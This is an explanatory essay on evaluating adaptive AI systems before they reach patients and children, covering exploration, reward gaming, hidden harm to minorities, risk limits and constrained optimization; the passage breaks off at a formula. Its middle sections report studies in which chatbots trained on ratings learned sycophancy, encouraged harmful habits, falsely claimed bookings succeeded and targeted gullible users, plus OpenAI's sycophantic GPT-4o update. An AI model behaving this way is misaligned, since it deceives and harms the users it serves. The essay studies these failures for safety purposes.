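# Evaluating adaptive AI systems before they reach patients and children

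## Adaptive systems and the people they serve

An adaptive AI system changes its behavior using data from its interactions with people. A tutoring program may learn from thousands of pupils' answers which exercise to set next, and a chatbot company may retrain its model on the replies that users liked. Most of the vocabulary for these systems comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a score for the results and shifts toward actions that scored well.

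The approach suits problems where nobody knows the best action in advance, but the program makes mistakes while it learns. A bad move in a practice game of chess harms no one, but a bad action in a classroom or hospital ward can affect a young child or an unconscious patient. This is why people want to evaluate these systems before they are used on anyone. Discussing that evaluation properly requires a few terms.

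### A reading tutor

A computer tutor might teach reading comprehension to eight-year-olds. A pupil reads a short passage and gets a question about it wrong twice. The tutor can then give her a hint ("look again at the second paragraph"), which leaves her to find the answer, or show her a worked example that answers a similar question about another passage, with every step written out.

Education researchers call the choice between giving and withholding information the assistance dilemma. *Enhancing a Student Productivity Model for Adaptive Problem-Solving Assistance* (2022) explains that withholding too much frustrates pupils and wastes their time, while giving too much leads to shallow learning and reduces their motivation to work things out alone. The better choice depends on the pupil and the question, so a developer might reasonably want the tutor to learn from experience which to choose.

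The tutor's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in a given situation. In symbols, π(a | s) is the probability that the tutor takes action a in situation s. The situation includes whatever the rule takes into account, such as the question, the number of failed attempts and the pupil's earlier answers. A tutor can therefore treat two pupils differently, or help the same pupil differently in March than in January, without any change to its policy. The tutor counts as adaptive only if data from use changes its policy.

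Suppose the version a school already uses gives a pupil who has failed twice a hint 80% of the time and a worked example 20% of the time. This is the *old policy*, which produced the existing records. An old policy can also be human, such as a teacher's habits. The developer now proposes to give the same pupils a hint 40% of the time and a worked example 60% of the time. This is the *candidate policy*, the one to be evaluated before launch.

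The *reward* is the number that training pushes the system to increase. For the tutor, it is 1 if the pupil answers the next question correctly and 0 otherwise. This is easy to measure, but it may be a poor guide to whether the tutor benefits her. A pupil can copy the pattern of a worked example, answer the next question correctly and remember none of it a few days later, and the reward is still 1.

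*Exploration* means trying actions whose effects are uncertain in order to learn from the results. If few pupils who failed twice have ever seen a worked example, the developer can learn more about worked examples by showing them to more pupils, some of whom would have done better with a hint. This can take a surprisingly large number of pupils. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (2025) describes a large online tutor whose developers compared several kinds of help on more than 1,300 biology questions. The kind of help made a statistically detectable difference to students' estimated ability on only 11% of the questions. On some measures, data from even hundreds of students per action was not enough to identify the best action reliably. The developers also had to define "best" with subject experts, and they settled on a reward that mixed two measures of success.

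### Three ways of learning

The tutor could learn continuously while in use, which researchers call online learning. Each answer would slightly change its probabilities, so a pupil who logs in at ten might be taught by a slightly different policy from a pupil who logs in at nine. The tutor would explore on whichever pupil came next, and there would be no natural point between pupils for anyone to inspect the policy.

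Under *periodic retraining*, pupils use one fixed version for a set period, such as a term, while the program stores their interactions. The developer then trains a new version on those interactions and can test it before releasing it.

The developer could also use offline learning, which trains a policy wholly from past records without letting it act on anyone during training. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, describes the aim as a policy better than the best behavior in the records, potentially in settings where learning live would be too expensive or unsafe. However, the records contain no outcomes for actions that nobody took. A policy that the developer trains once in this way and then freezes is not adaptive. If the developer later trains again on records that the new policy has generated, the process becomes periodic retraining.

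The public evidence on which of these methods products use in 2026 is patchy. For chatbots, the clearest documented case is periodic retraining. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta collected "Love" reactions from users of its Meta AI chatbot and trained a model to predict which replies would earn one. Meta used these predictions as part of the reward for training new versions of the chatbot, which it then tested on live users.

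*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) finds that medical reinforcement learning is usually done offline because unsafe exploration on patients is unacceptable, and that most of the work consists of studies of old data that never reached routine care. Mobile health is the main exception. The HeartSteps studies, which sent people prompts to be more active, helped establish the use of contextual bandits, methods that choose each action based on the current situation and learn from the result. The exception makes sense because a badly timed prompt to go for a walk is only a nuisance, unlike a badly timed dose of a blood-pressure drug, which can kill.

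Education sits somewhere in between. The developers of the large biology tutor compared candidate policies on logged data before they evaluated one live.

Well-documented commercial products that learn continuously from patients or children are hard to find, but this is weak evidence that none exist, because outsiders often cannot tell how or when a company updates its model. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from the Virginia legislature's technology commission, observes that technology companies also guard their data and testing reports closely.

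### How many young people, and which ones

Many young people already ask chatbots for advice when they are upset. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. Weighted to the population, the results show that 19.2%, or about eight million people, had at some time asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. The survey listed Meta AI among its examples of chatbots.

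A much larger survey in England, *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents* (Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues, 2026), found a much lower rate, with only 2.7% of 24,132 students having used AI for mental health support in the past year. Part of the gap comes from when the English students were surveyed (February to May 2025) and their ages (mostly 11 to 18). The wording probably matters too. The English researchers listed AI among other sources of mental health support, such as websites and specialist services, whereas the American researchers asked what people did with chatbots. A teenager who tells a chatbot about a horrible day might say yes to the American question but not think to tick the box in the English survey.

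The American wording seems more useful for judging exposure, since the chatbot has to answer the unhappy teenager whether or not she thinks of the exchange as "support". Broader questions produce higher figures still. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which 68% had asked AI for advice of some kind and 33% had used it as a companion.

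These users differ from their age group as a whole. Okechukwu and colleagues found higher use for mental health support among students who had more symptoms of depression and anxiety, had harmed themselves, or were often lonely. A system that behaves well toward the average teenager may still be used disproportionately by those whom a mistake would harm most.

### What vulnerability means

*Vulnerability* means being less able than a healthy adult using the same system to notice harm, refuse it, report it or recover from it. A reduction in any one of these abilities is enough.

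These four were chosen because ordinary product launches depend on all of them, usually without anyone saying so. Customers notice the fault, stop using the product, complain, and recover from any harm, and the company fixes the next version. When one of those steps fails, harm can continue for a long time before it shows up in anyone's data.

Vulnerability can be *lasting*, staying with a person across settings for months or years, or *situational*, beginning and ending with a particular condition or circumstance.

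Children remain vulnerable for years, although less so as they grow up. *The Rise of AI Companions*, a policy brief from the Canadian children's hospital SickKids, cites research in which children were less likely to challenge a reply, clear up a misunderstanding or identify an error when talking with an AI system than with a person. An eight-year-old who gets too many worked examples doesn't know that she is learning less, and she may well enjoy the lessons more. Reporting is also weak among older children. McBain and colleagues found that 63.3% of the young people who took mental health advice from a chatbot had told nobody about it. Age limits don't reliably keep children away either. Most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13, but OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports survey results showing that nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds have used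 a chatbot or AI companion.

A deeply sedated patient in intensive care cannot notice, refuse or report anything, and severe illness leaves the body less able to recover from a mistake. Much of this vulnerability ends when the sedation wears off, but until then nurses, doctors and relatives have to notice problems and refuse treatment on the patient's behalf. Clinicians may accept, alter, delay or ignore a recommendation, so the patient's treatment results from what Zhao calls a joint human–AI policy. Evaluators need to test that joint policy, because a dosing program that looks safe on its own may be unsafe when used by a tired team that has stopped checking it.

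An adult in a mental-health crisis is harder to recognize as vulnerable because he is awake, can type, and can close the app. But he is less able to notice harm, since a reply that confirms his hopelessness may strike him as honest, and shame or exhaustion may keep him from telling anyone. If the harm is suicide, recovery may be impossible. His vulnerability is situational and can begin in the middle of a conversation, months after he signed up in good health, so no age check or intake form would have detected it.

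A healthy adult who becomes dependent on a chatbot is a harder case for the definition. When she opens her account, all four abilities are intact. Six months later she talks to the chatbot for three hours every evening, has let most of her friendships lapse and feels panicky when the service is down. By then she is vulnerable. She is less able to refuse because leaving has become painful, she has fewer people to help her recover, and she may not have noticed the change because it came in small steps. Her vulnerability is situational, but using the product caused it. The definition covers her case only if someone applies it repeatedly during use, since a single check at sign-up would miss her.

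JCOTS found documented emotional harms correlated with chatbot use in both adults and minors, but little evidence of a general causal link between particular design features and those harms. In *Child AI Safety*, Mock and Parham (2026) describe the evaluation company Vals AI's tests for young users, which treat unhealthy attachment and dependence as a separate category. Among other things, they want to catch conversations in which each reply is reasonable but the exchange as a whole is unhealthy.

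The definition concerns whether a person is able to stop using an app, so it does not cover someone who spends too long on one but could stop tomorrow and would rather not. The difference is hard to see from the outside, but a rough test is whether people who have decided to cut down manage to do so.

A second doubt is whether the adult was healthy at the start. In the Gallup survey, young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but as Gault notes, the researchers could not tell which came first. The answer matters for assigning blame and for knowing whether a redesign would help, but it matters less for deciding how carefully to test the system, since someone with reduced abilities is using it either way.

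### Testing a policy and testing the rule that changes it

Evaluating the candidate tutor could mean evaluating either of two things. The candidate policy is fixed at 40% hints and 60% worked examples for pupils who have failed twice. For a given population of pupils, there is one answer to how often they would get the next question right under this policy, and one answer to how many would give up.

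An adaptive tutor also has a *learning rule*, the procedure that turns the current policy and the latest data into the next policy:

π₍ₜ₊₁₎ = L(πₜ, Dₜ)

Here πₜ is the policy in use during period t, Dₜ is the data gathered in that period, and L is the learning rule. The candidate policy is only the starting point, π₀. Every later policy depends on data that did not exist when the evaluator approved the candidate.

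An adaptive tutor that starts with the same approved policy in every school can, by chance, settle on the worse kind of help in some of them. Suppose the tutor follows a simple rule: once ten pupils have received each kind of help, it always gives the kind with the better average so far. Suppose also that 60% of pupils answer the next question correctly after a worked example and 55% after a hint. Worked examples are better, but with only ten pupils in each group, the binomial formula gives a 32% chance that hints will be ahead through luck. If the developer installs the tutor in many schools, about a third of them will therefore switch every struggling pupil to hints. Those schools then stop giving worked examples and collect no new evidence about them, so the mistake stays unless the average for hints later drops below the old average for worked examples.

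To evaluate the learning rule, someone would have to run it many times on different streams of pupils, ideally simulated, and look at performance throughout learning as well as at the end. Researchers already do something like this for systems that learn online, typically by plotting performance against the number of interactions. *Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning Evaluation Methodologies* (Sujit and Braga, 2022) proposes a corresponding test for offline learners, which plots performance against the amount of training data. Low early performance matters little in a benchmark if the final score is good, but in a school it means that particular children got the wrong help.

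Approval of a policy therefore does not extend to the rule that will go on changing it. A developer can deal with this by treating every new version as a fresh candidate and testing it again, which periodic retraining allows and continuous learning makes very awkward. Alternatively, the evaluator can approve a learning rule within limits, for instance by requiring that the share of worked examples stay between 40% and 70%, and test the worst policy in that range. This is manageable for a tutor with two actions. It is much less so for a chatbot, whose policy covers every conversation anyone might start. (Whether a changed system counts as a new one in law is a separate matter.)

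Even a frozen policy can become unsuitable over time, because the people it serves change. Zhao argues that material drift after launch, in patients or in the way a hospital works, should trigger a review, a return to an earlier version or a new evaluation. The same applies to the tutor. Next year's eight-year-olds will have had different teachers, so the split between hints and worked examples that suited this year's class may not suit them.

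## Why learning from live users can cause harm

The argument for checking an adaptive system before it reaches patients or children has five premises:

1. Exploration gives some people worse actions than they would otherwise have received.
2. The reward can rise while people become worse off.
3. Harm can fall on a few people and disappear in the average.
4. Vulnerable people are less able to signal that something is wrong.
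5. Some harm is permanent.

The evidence for these five claims varies a lot in quality. Even if all of them are true, checking a system before release is only worthwhile if the check can find the harm and the delay does less damage than the check prevents.

### 1. Exploration gives some people worse actions

Suppose again that 60% of struggling pupils answer the reading tutor's next question correctly after a worked example and 55% after a hint, but nobody knows this yet. To find out which works better, the tutor gives 1,000 struggling pupils one or the other at random. About 500 get the hint, so the group answers about 25 fewer questions correctly than if everyone had seen a worked example. Researchers call this shortfall *regret*. The pupils who got the hint mostly don't benefit from what the tutor learns, because they have moved on to another question by the time the policy improves.

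Companies explore on a larger scale when they run A/B tests, which randomly assign live users to different versions of a product. In Meta's test of training on "Love" reactions, Han and colleagues compared three versions of the chatbot, each of which answered at least a million prompts. The version that gave the most weight to Love reactions scored 16% lower than the baseline on Meta's offline measure of helpfulness. It also tended to end conversations for no reason, and in one exchange it repeatedly said "bye" to a user typing gibberish.

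Comparing live learning to medical trials, which most people consider ethical, is a good defense when experts honestly disagree about which action is better, as they might with hints and worked examples. Nobody can say before the results are in which group is getting the worse treatment, and a school that never experiments may give every pupil the worse kind of help for years. But a medical trial also has consent, a committee that can stop it, and a short list of treatments that doctors consider defensible. A learning program chooses from whatever actions its developer allows, which for a chatbot means almost anything it can write.

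### 2. The reward can rise while people become worse off

The best classroom evidence comes from a field experiment with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025). In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam on similar problems without help.

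The researchers randomly assigned classrooms to three conditions for the practice period. Some students had only their books and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model (GPT-4) but came with the correct solutions, the teachers' list of common mistakes, and instructions to give hints without revealing the answer.

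| Help during practice | Average practice score | Average exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

Compared with the control group, GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and had no detectable effect on exam scores.

The students' most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?" When Bastani and colleagues repeatedly asked it this question, it answered correctly only 51% of the time. They concluded that the main problem was students using the chatbot as a crutch, rather than being misled by its wrong answers.

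The experiment showed a gap between practice and exam performance, and practice performance is much like the reading tutor's reward. Neither chatbot was adaptive, so the experiment didn't show a system learning to exploit that gap. Practice scores would have misled a developer deciding whether to offer GPT Base or nothing, but not one choosing between the two chatbots, since GPT Tutor did better on both practice and exams. Students took the exams at the end of the same sessions, so the results are weak evidence of what they remembered months later.

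For chatbots that give personal advice, the user's rating is the closest thing to a practice score. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 American participants on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic one became about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet across the experiments, people rated sycophantic replies as better and were more inclined to use the sycophantic chatbot again.

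Some of those 800 people may have been in the right, in which case a chatbot that agreed with them did no harm. The other two experiments avoid this problem by using scenarios in which a large online community had judged the person to be in the wrong, and the effects were larger. However, participants in those experiments only imagined themselves in the situation.

Similar evidence comes from ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that a user might come away with distorted beliefs, or might hand over value judgments or personal decisions to the chatbot. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe signs received a thumbs-up more often than average. The study mostly measured the potential for harm, since a transcript rarely shows what the user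 did next.

Ratings still have some value. Han and colleagues found that new users who gave more Love reactions were more likely to keep using Meta AI, and that Love and helpfulness scores generally rose together. A model trained to predict Love reactions also did very well at forecasting how ten earlier versions of the chatbot would fare with users, with a correlation of 0.95.

But Meta had not trained those ten versions to win Love reactions, and the relationship changed once it did. In the records, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a Love reaction, probably because people tend to leave one at the end of a pleasant chat. After training, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% in the baseline to 2.8% in the most heavily trained version, which also asked about half as many follow-up questions. A measure that tracks the quality of ordinary replies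 can become a poor guide once a model is trained to score well on it.

### 3. Harm can fall on a few people and disappear in the average

Suppose a new version of a chatbot makes 98% of its users better off by 1 point on some scale of well-being and makes the other 2% worse off by 20 points. The average change is

0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−20) = 0.98 − 0.40 = +0.58

and a company that looks only at the average will see an improvement. If the chatbot has a million users, the new version has seriously harmed 20,000 of them. The average would stay positive until each of those people lost 49 points. Testing on more users doesn't help, because a larger sample only measures the +0.58 more precisely. The company has to look at the 2% separately, and for that it needs some idea of who they are.

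The real figures could look even better than this, because companies usually measure ratings rather than well-being. If the 2% like the replies that harm them, their ratings will go up along with everyone else's.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested whether training on ratings could produce a chatbot like this. The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked with users simulated by another language model, which rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-downs, retrained the model on both, and repeated the process with the new version until ratings stopped rising.

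They did this in four settings. At first, every simulated user was "gameable", meaning that a harmful reply could win a good rating.

- **Therapy talk:** Users described a problem such as drinking or gambling. The model learned to encourage it. It told one pharmacist with a gambling habit that selling medication from her workplace was a "clever" plan and advised her on how to keep anyone from noticing.
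- **Booking assistance:** Users asked for a ticket or reservation, but the booking tool always failed. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk users out of wanting it.
- **Action advice:** Users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and simulated users took the harmful action much more often.
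- **Political questions:** The model learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user seemed to hold, however extreme.

Real people in therapy don't all want approval for their worst habits, so the researchers then mixed gameable users with others who rated honest advice highly. The model received a short profile of each user, which described gameable users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

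Because the profiles may have made targeting too easy, Williams and colleagues did further runs with equal numbers of gameable and other users. They replaced the telling description with a favorite color, red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than before. When the two groups began with identical profiles and messages, the model had to identify gameable users during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with the others.

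Standard evaluations mostly missed this harmful behavior. The trained models' scores on published tests of sycophancy and toxic language often barely changed, and those of the therapy model trained with 2% gameable users did not change at all. This is probably because general tests contain few of the cues that set off the behavior.

The researchers also tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harm, but they improved the models' scores on the standard tests, so a developer could easily have thought the problem was solved. The second was to have a stronger language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to steer users away from making them, which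 is harder to detect.

The main limitation is that no real person took part. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes between how often a model tries to manipulate people and how far it changes what they believe or do. Williams and colleagues could study only the model's attempts, not their effect on people. They acknowledge that parts of the setup were unrealistic, such as the booking tool that never worked, and say they wanted to show that such behavior can emerge, not estimate how often it does. The main model, Llama-3-8B, was also small and is now old, although the researchers saw harmful behavior increase in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

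The follow-up *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) suggests that the result is real but less general than it first appeared. The researchers trained 11 models in three of the four settings, using a different training method and making half the users gameable. Larger models targeted gameable users much less than smaller ones did in therapy talk, but more in action advice and political questions. The difference came partly from telling the model that it was a therapist, which seems to have made the larger models more cautious. It also came partly from whether the model had to infer a user's wish for approval from the user's writing. Most of the seven safety benchmarks the researchers examined did not predict which models would become harmful. These users were simulated too, and the largest model had only 14 billion parameters.

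There is some evidence about newer models, but it concerns instructions rather than learning. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) secretly instructed 15 models, including recent ones from OpenAI and Google, to steer customers toward an option the models would not otherwise have recommended. Fourteen did so, and 12 used a customer's distress or money troubles to push the option. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed the hidden goal in at most 2.1% of its replies. Many current models can therefore use a vulnerability against the person who reveals it, but developers can evidently train a model not to do this. It is unknown whether repeated training on real users' ratings would bring the behavior back.

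The average gain of 0.58 in the therapy experiment is a poor reason not to check for harm. Most medicines harm a few of the people who take them, and doctors still prescribe them, but that harm often comes from the same chemical effect as the benefit. In the experiment, the model didn't need to encourage a gambler in order to give good advice to everyone else, so a developer who found the problem could have removed the harm and kept the benefit.

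### 4. Vulnerable people are less able to signal harm

In the Turkish experiment, students who had used GPT Base did worse on the exam but didn't think they had done worse or learned less. Students who had used GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done significantly better than they would have without it. A developer who relied on student surveys would have missed the lost learning.

These were ordinary high school students, and the sycophancy experiments tested ordinary adults. People less able to notice or report harm will presumably do worse. Users also give little feedback. Only about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages received a Love reaction, and these reactions came disproportionately from certain kinds of conversation, such as companionship and personal writing. A sedated patient gives no ratings, and a lonely teenager who gives every reply a heart adds many misleading ones.

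Nurses and teachers can speak up for patients and children, but only about harm they can see. A teacher was present at every session of the Turkish experiment and could see students solving more problems during practice. The harm to their learning became visible only when they took an exam without the chatbot.

### 5. Some harm is permanent

Students who do badly on one mathematics exam can study the topic again, but other mistakes are harder to repair. Sharma and colleagues found users who had sent personal messages drafted by Claude and regretted it afterward, including one who said "it wasn't me". They could apologize but not unsend the message. The most serious harms are irreversible, such as a fatal dose of a drug or the suicides that news reports and lawsuits have linked to chatbots.

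Whether harm is permanent matters because learning from experience relies on later improvements to make up for the harm early mistakes cause. If an early mistake kills someone, only other people benefit from those improvements.

However, failing to help can cause harm that is just as permanent. A patient may die while a better dosing policy is still being tested, and a child who falls far behind in reading at eight may never catch up. The risk of permanent harm is therefore a reason to take care over whichever choice carries more of it, which may be delaying a system rather than launching it.

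### An evaluation that missed the harm

In April 2025, OpenAI evaluated an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and was satisfied with the results. It released the update but withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

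Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but none specifically identified sycophancy, and none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured it. OpenAI launched the new version on the strength of the evaluations and the A/B test, despite the testers' concerns.

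OpenAI began releasing an updated version of GPT‑4o in ChatGPT on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI knew something was wrong. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

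OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems with a model's behavior block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' judgment. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes offer new versions to volunteers first, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

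The account comes from the company responsible, which described its explanation of the cause as an early assessment and didn't say how many people the update harmed. Still, it is unusually frank, and it shows that evaluating a system before launch is of little use if nobody measures the relevant harm. The A/B test was misleading because sycophancy is a fault that users tend to like, so more of the same testing would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision.

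OpenAI also concludes, correctly, that real-world use reveals problems that evaluations miss. Live use revealed this one within three days, but the update seems to have made ChatGPT more flattering in general, so hundreds of millions of people were in a position to notice. If it had flattered only the 2% of users most likely to act on bad advice, the rest would have had no problem to report.

### The cost of waiting

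The most serious argument against testing first is that delay also harms people. KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* describes a fall 2023 experiment in which fewer than 200 undergraduates learned more than twice as much with an AI tutor as in their usual physics class. The study was small and the students were hardly typical, but if a tutor for struggling readers worked half as well, a class of children would learn less than they could have during each term of extra testing.

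A simple calculation shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose a candidate policy has a probability q of being harmful. If it is good, it benefits users by B points a month compared with what they have now. If it is harmful, it costs them H points a month until someone notices, which takes M months. A test takes T months and catches a harmful policy with probability d. Assuming that the test itself harms nobody and never rejects a good policy, testing first is better when

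d × q × H × M > (1 − q) × B × T

Testing a policy before launch is worthwhile if the harm it prevents exceeds the benefit users lose while they wait. Suppose a policy has a 10% chance of being harmful. It would bring 1 point of benefit a month if it is safe and do 5 points of harm a month if it is not, and a three-month test would catch half of all harmful policies. If the harm would otherwise go unnoticed for a year, the test prevents 3 points of expected harm while users lose 2.7 points of expected benefit, so the test is barely worthwhile. If someone would notice the harm after a month, the test prevents only 0.25 points, and launching without it is better.

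H is large when harm is permanent. M is long when users can't report a problem or when averaging hides it. If a test measures the wrong thing, d is close to zero, and waiting for the test isn't justified however large the potential harm. This was true of OpenAI's evaluations of the GPT-4o update with respect to sycophancy.

People who favor launching quickly can add that current practice is itself a policy, often an untested one. A teacher's habit of giving hints has probably never been tested in a trial, and neither have many of doctors' habits in choosing doses. Demanding proof for the new policy but not for the old one can protect the old one just because it came first.

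This argument holds when current practice is clearly doing badly and the new policy's mistakes would be mild and show up quickly, as with prompts to go for a walk.

The argument is much weaker for a program that doses unconscious patients. Doctors' habits may never have been tested in a trial, but hospitals have watched the results for years and have some idea of how those habits go wrong, while nobody has that experience with the new program. The argument also fails for most updates to an existing product, because B is then only the difference between the new version and the one people already have. If OpenAI had held back the GPT-4o update for a month to test for sycophancy, users would have spent that month with the previous version of ChatGPT, which OpenAI later restored anyway.

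If nobody has tested the old policy, evaluators can test it alongside the new one. The Turkish school did this by keeping some classes on books and notes while others used the chatbots, in sessions that covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics. Some students learned less as a result, but far fewer than would have if the school had given everyone GPT Base for the whole year and judged it by their practice scores.

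## What a risk limit is and who sets it

A test before launch can stop a policy only if someone has decided how much harm is too much. OpenAI had not decided this for sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update. A *risk limit* is a ceiling on a stated harm and the required probability of staying within it.

A risk limit is a requirement specific enough that someone could show a system had broken it, such as "Over a term, at most 2% of pupils will fall below the reading level they started at, and we must be 95% sure of this." "The tutor must be safe" is too vague to qualify. Whoever writes a limit like the first has to choose a harm, a period, a group of people, a ceiling and a degree of confidence, and any of these choices can decide whether a policy passes. The period is easy to overlook, but risk accumulates over repeated decisions. If a dosing program has a 1% chance of a dangerous error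 in each decision, a patient has a 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18% chance of at least one such error over twenty independent decisions.

### Four ways to cap harm

In the earlier chatbot example, the update makes 98% of users 1 point better off and 2% of users 20 points worse off. Let X be the number of points a user loses, so a gain of 1 point is X = −1.

| Kind of limit | What it caps | Figure for this update |
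|---|---|---|
| Average harm | E[X] | −0.58, a net gain |
| Probability of a harmful event | Pr(X > 5) | 2% |
| Worst few percent of outcomes | CVaR of X, worst 5% | 7.4 points lost |
| Ban | Probability of a forbidden action | Must be 0, whatever the outcomes |

A limit on average harm lets one person's gain cancel another's loss. That is fine for small harms that everyone shares, such as minutes wasted on a slow tutor, but medical researchers also use such limits for more serious harms. In *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a program on records of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They separated the reward from a set of safety costs and limited the expected total of each cost. They reasoned that a reward based on a general score of organ function pushes patients toward health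 without ensuring that every state along the way is safe. A limit on an expected total doesn't ensure that either, and Zhao warns that such limits may be too weak when a violation is rare but severe.

A limit on the probability of a harmful event prevents some users' gains from offsetting other users' losses. If at most 1% of users may lose more than 5 points, an update that makes 2% lose that much fails, however much the other 98% benefit. The weakness of such a limit is that it doesn't measure how far losses exceed the threshold. The figure in the table would still be 2% if those users lost 200 points each instead of 20.

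*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average harm among the people who fare worst. For a chosen level α, such as 0.95 for the worst 5%, the formula is

CVaR_α(X) = min over c of { c + E[max(X − c, 0)] / (1 − α) }

The best value of c is the harm at the edge of the worst 5%, and the other term adds the average excess beyond that edge. Here c = −1, because the worst-off 5% are the 2% who lose 20 points and another 3% who gain one. The result is −1 + (0.02 × 21)/0.05 = 7.4 points. With losses of 200 points it would be 79.4, so CVaR does respond to severity. It also depends heavily on α, the share of the population counted as the tail. For the worst 2% the figure is 20 points, and for the worst half it is a small gain, so a company allowed to choose α after seeing the results can usually find a value that gives the result it wants.

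A *ban* sets the probability of an action to zero. For a dosing program, this can be a line of code that blocks any dose above a maximum, and checking it takes no statistics. Bans are much harder to enforce for chatbots. "Never encourage a suicidal user to harm himself" forbids a meaning that can be worded in endlessly many ways, and the filter that has to recognize it will miss some. The developer can honestly promise only a low probability of such encouragement, even if the company's policy says "never".

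### Why a large penalty is not a ban

Zhao says that hard clinical exclusions should not exist only as large negative rewards, because optimization can trade them away. Suppose a chatbot loses 1,000 points whenever it gives a forbidden reply, and some change in training raises users' ratings by 0.01 points per conversation but causes one forbidden reply in every 200,000 conversations. The expected penalty is 1,000/200,000 = 0.005 points per conversation. This is less than the gain, so training will favor the change, even though it causes five forbidden replies in every million conversations.

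Raising the penalty for a violation increases the benefit needed to outweigh it, but a large enough benefit still can. An infinite penalty would prevent this, but a language model gives almost every string of words, including violations, some tiny probability. Every version of the chatbot, good or bad, would therefore score minus infinity, which would make the scores useless for training.

Sometimes no penalty gives the right answer. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, show this with a small example. The goal is to choose x between 0 and π/2 to minimize a loss, cos x, while keeping a harm, sin x, at or below 0.5. The best choice is x = π/6, with a loss of 0.87. The penalty method, which minimizes cos x + c sin x instead, never picks π/6 for any value of c. It picks x = π/2 when c is below 1, where the harm is 1, twice the limit, and x = 0 when c is above 1, where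 there is no harm but the loss is as large as it can be. The curves were chosen to cause this failure. In better-behaved (convex) problems a correct penalty exists, but the developer still has to find it, usually by training repeatedly.

Ramirez and colleagues also object that a penalty can obscure a loosening of the rule, and this objection matters more for who sets the limit. Cutting a penalty from 1,000 to 800 looks like routine tuning, but raising the permitted rate of forbidden replies from one in a million to five in a million plainly loosens the rule, and outsiders can argue with it. Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties for mere preferences, and they concede that a model can meet a limit on its training data and break it on new data.

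### How sure to be

The gap between old and new data is the reason a risk limit needs a probability as well as a ceiling. Nobody knows a policy's true rate of harm, and an estimate from a few hundred records may look good by luck. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, published in *Science* in 2019, proposed writing the requirement as

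Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

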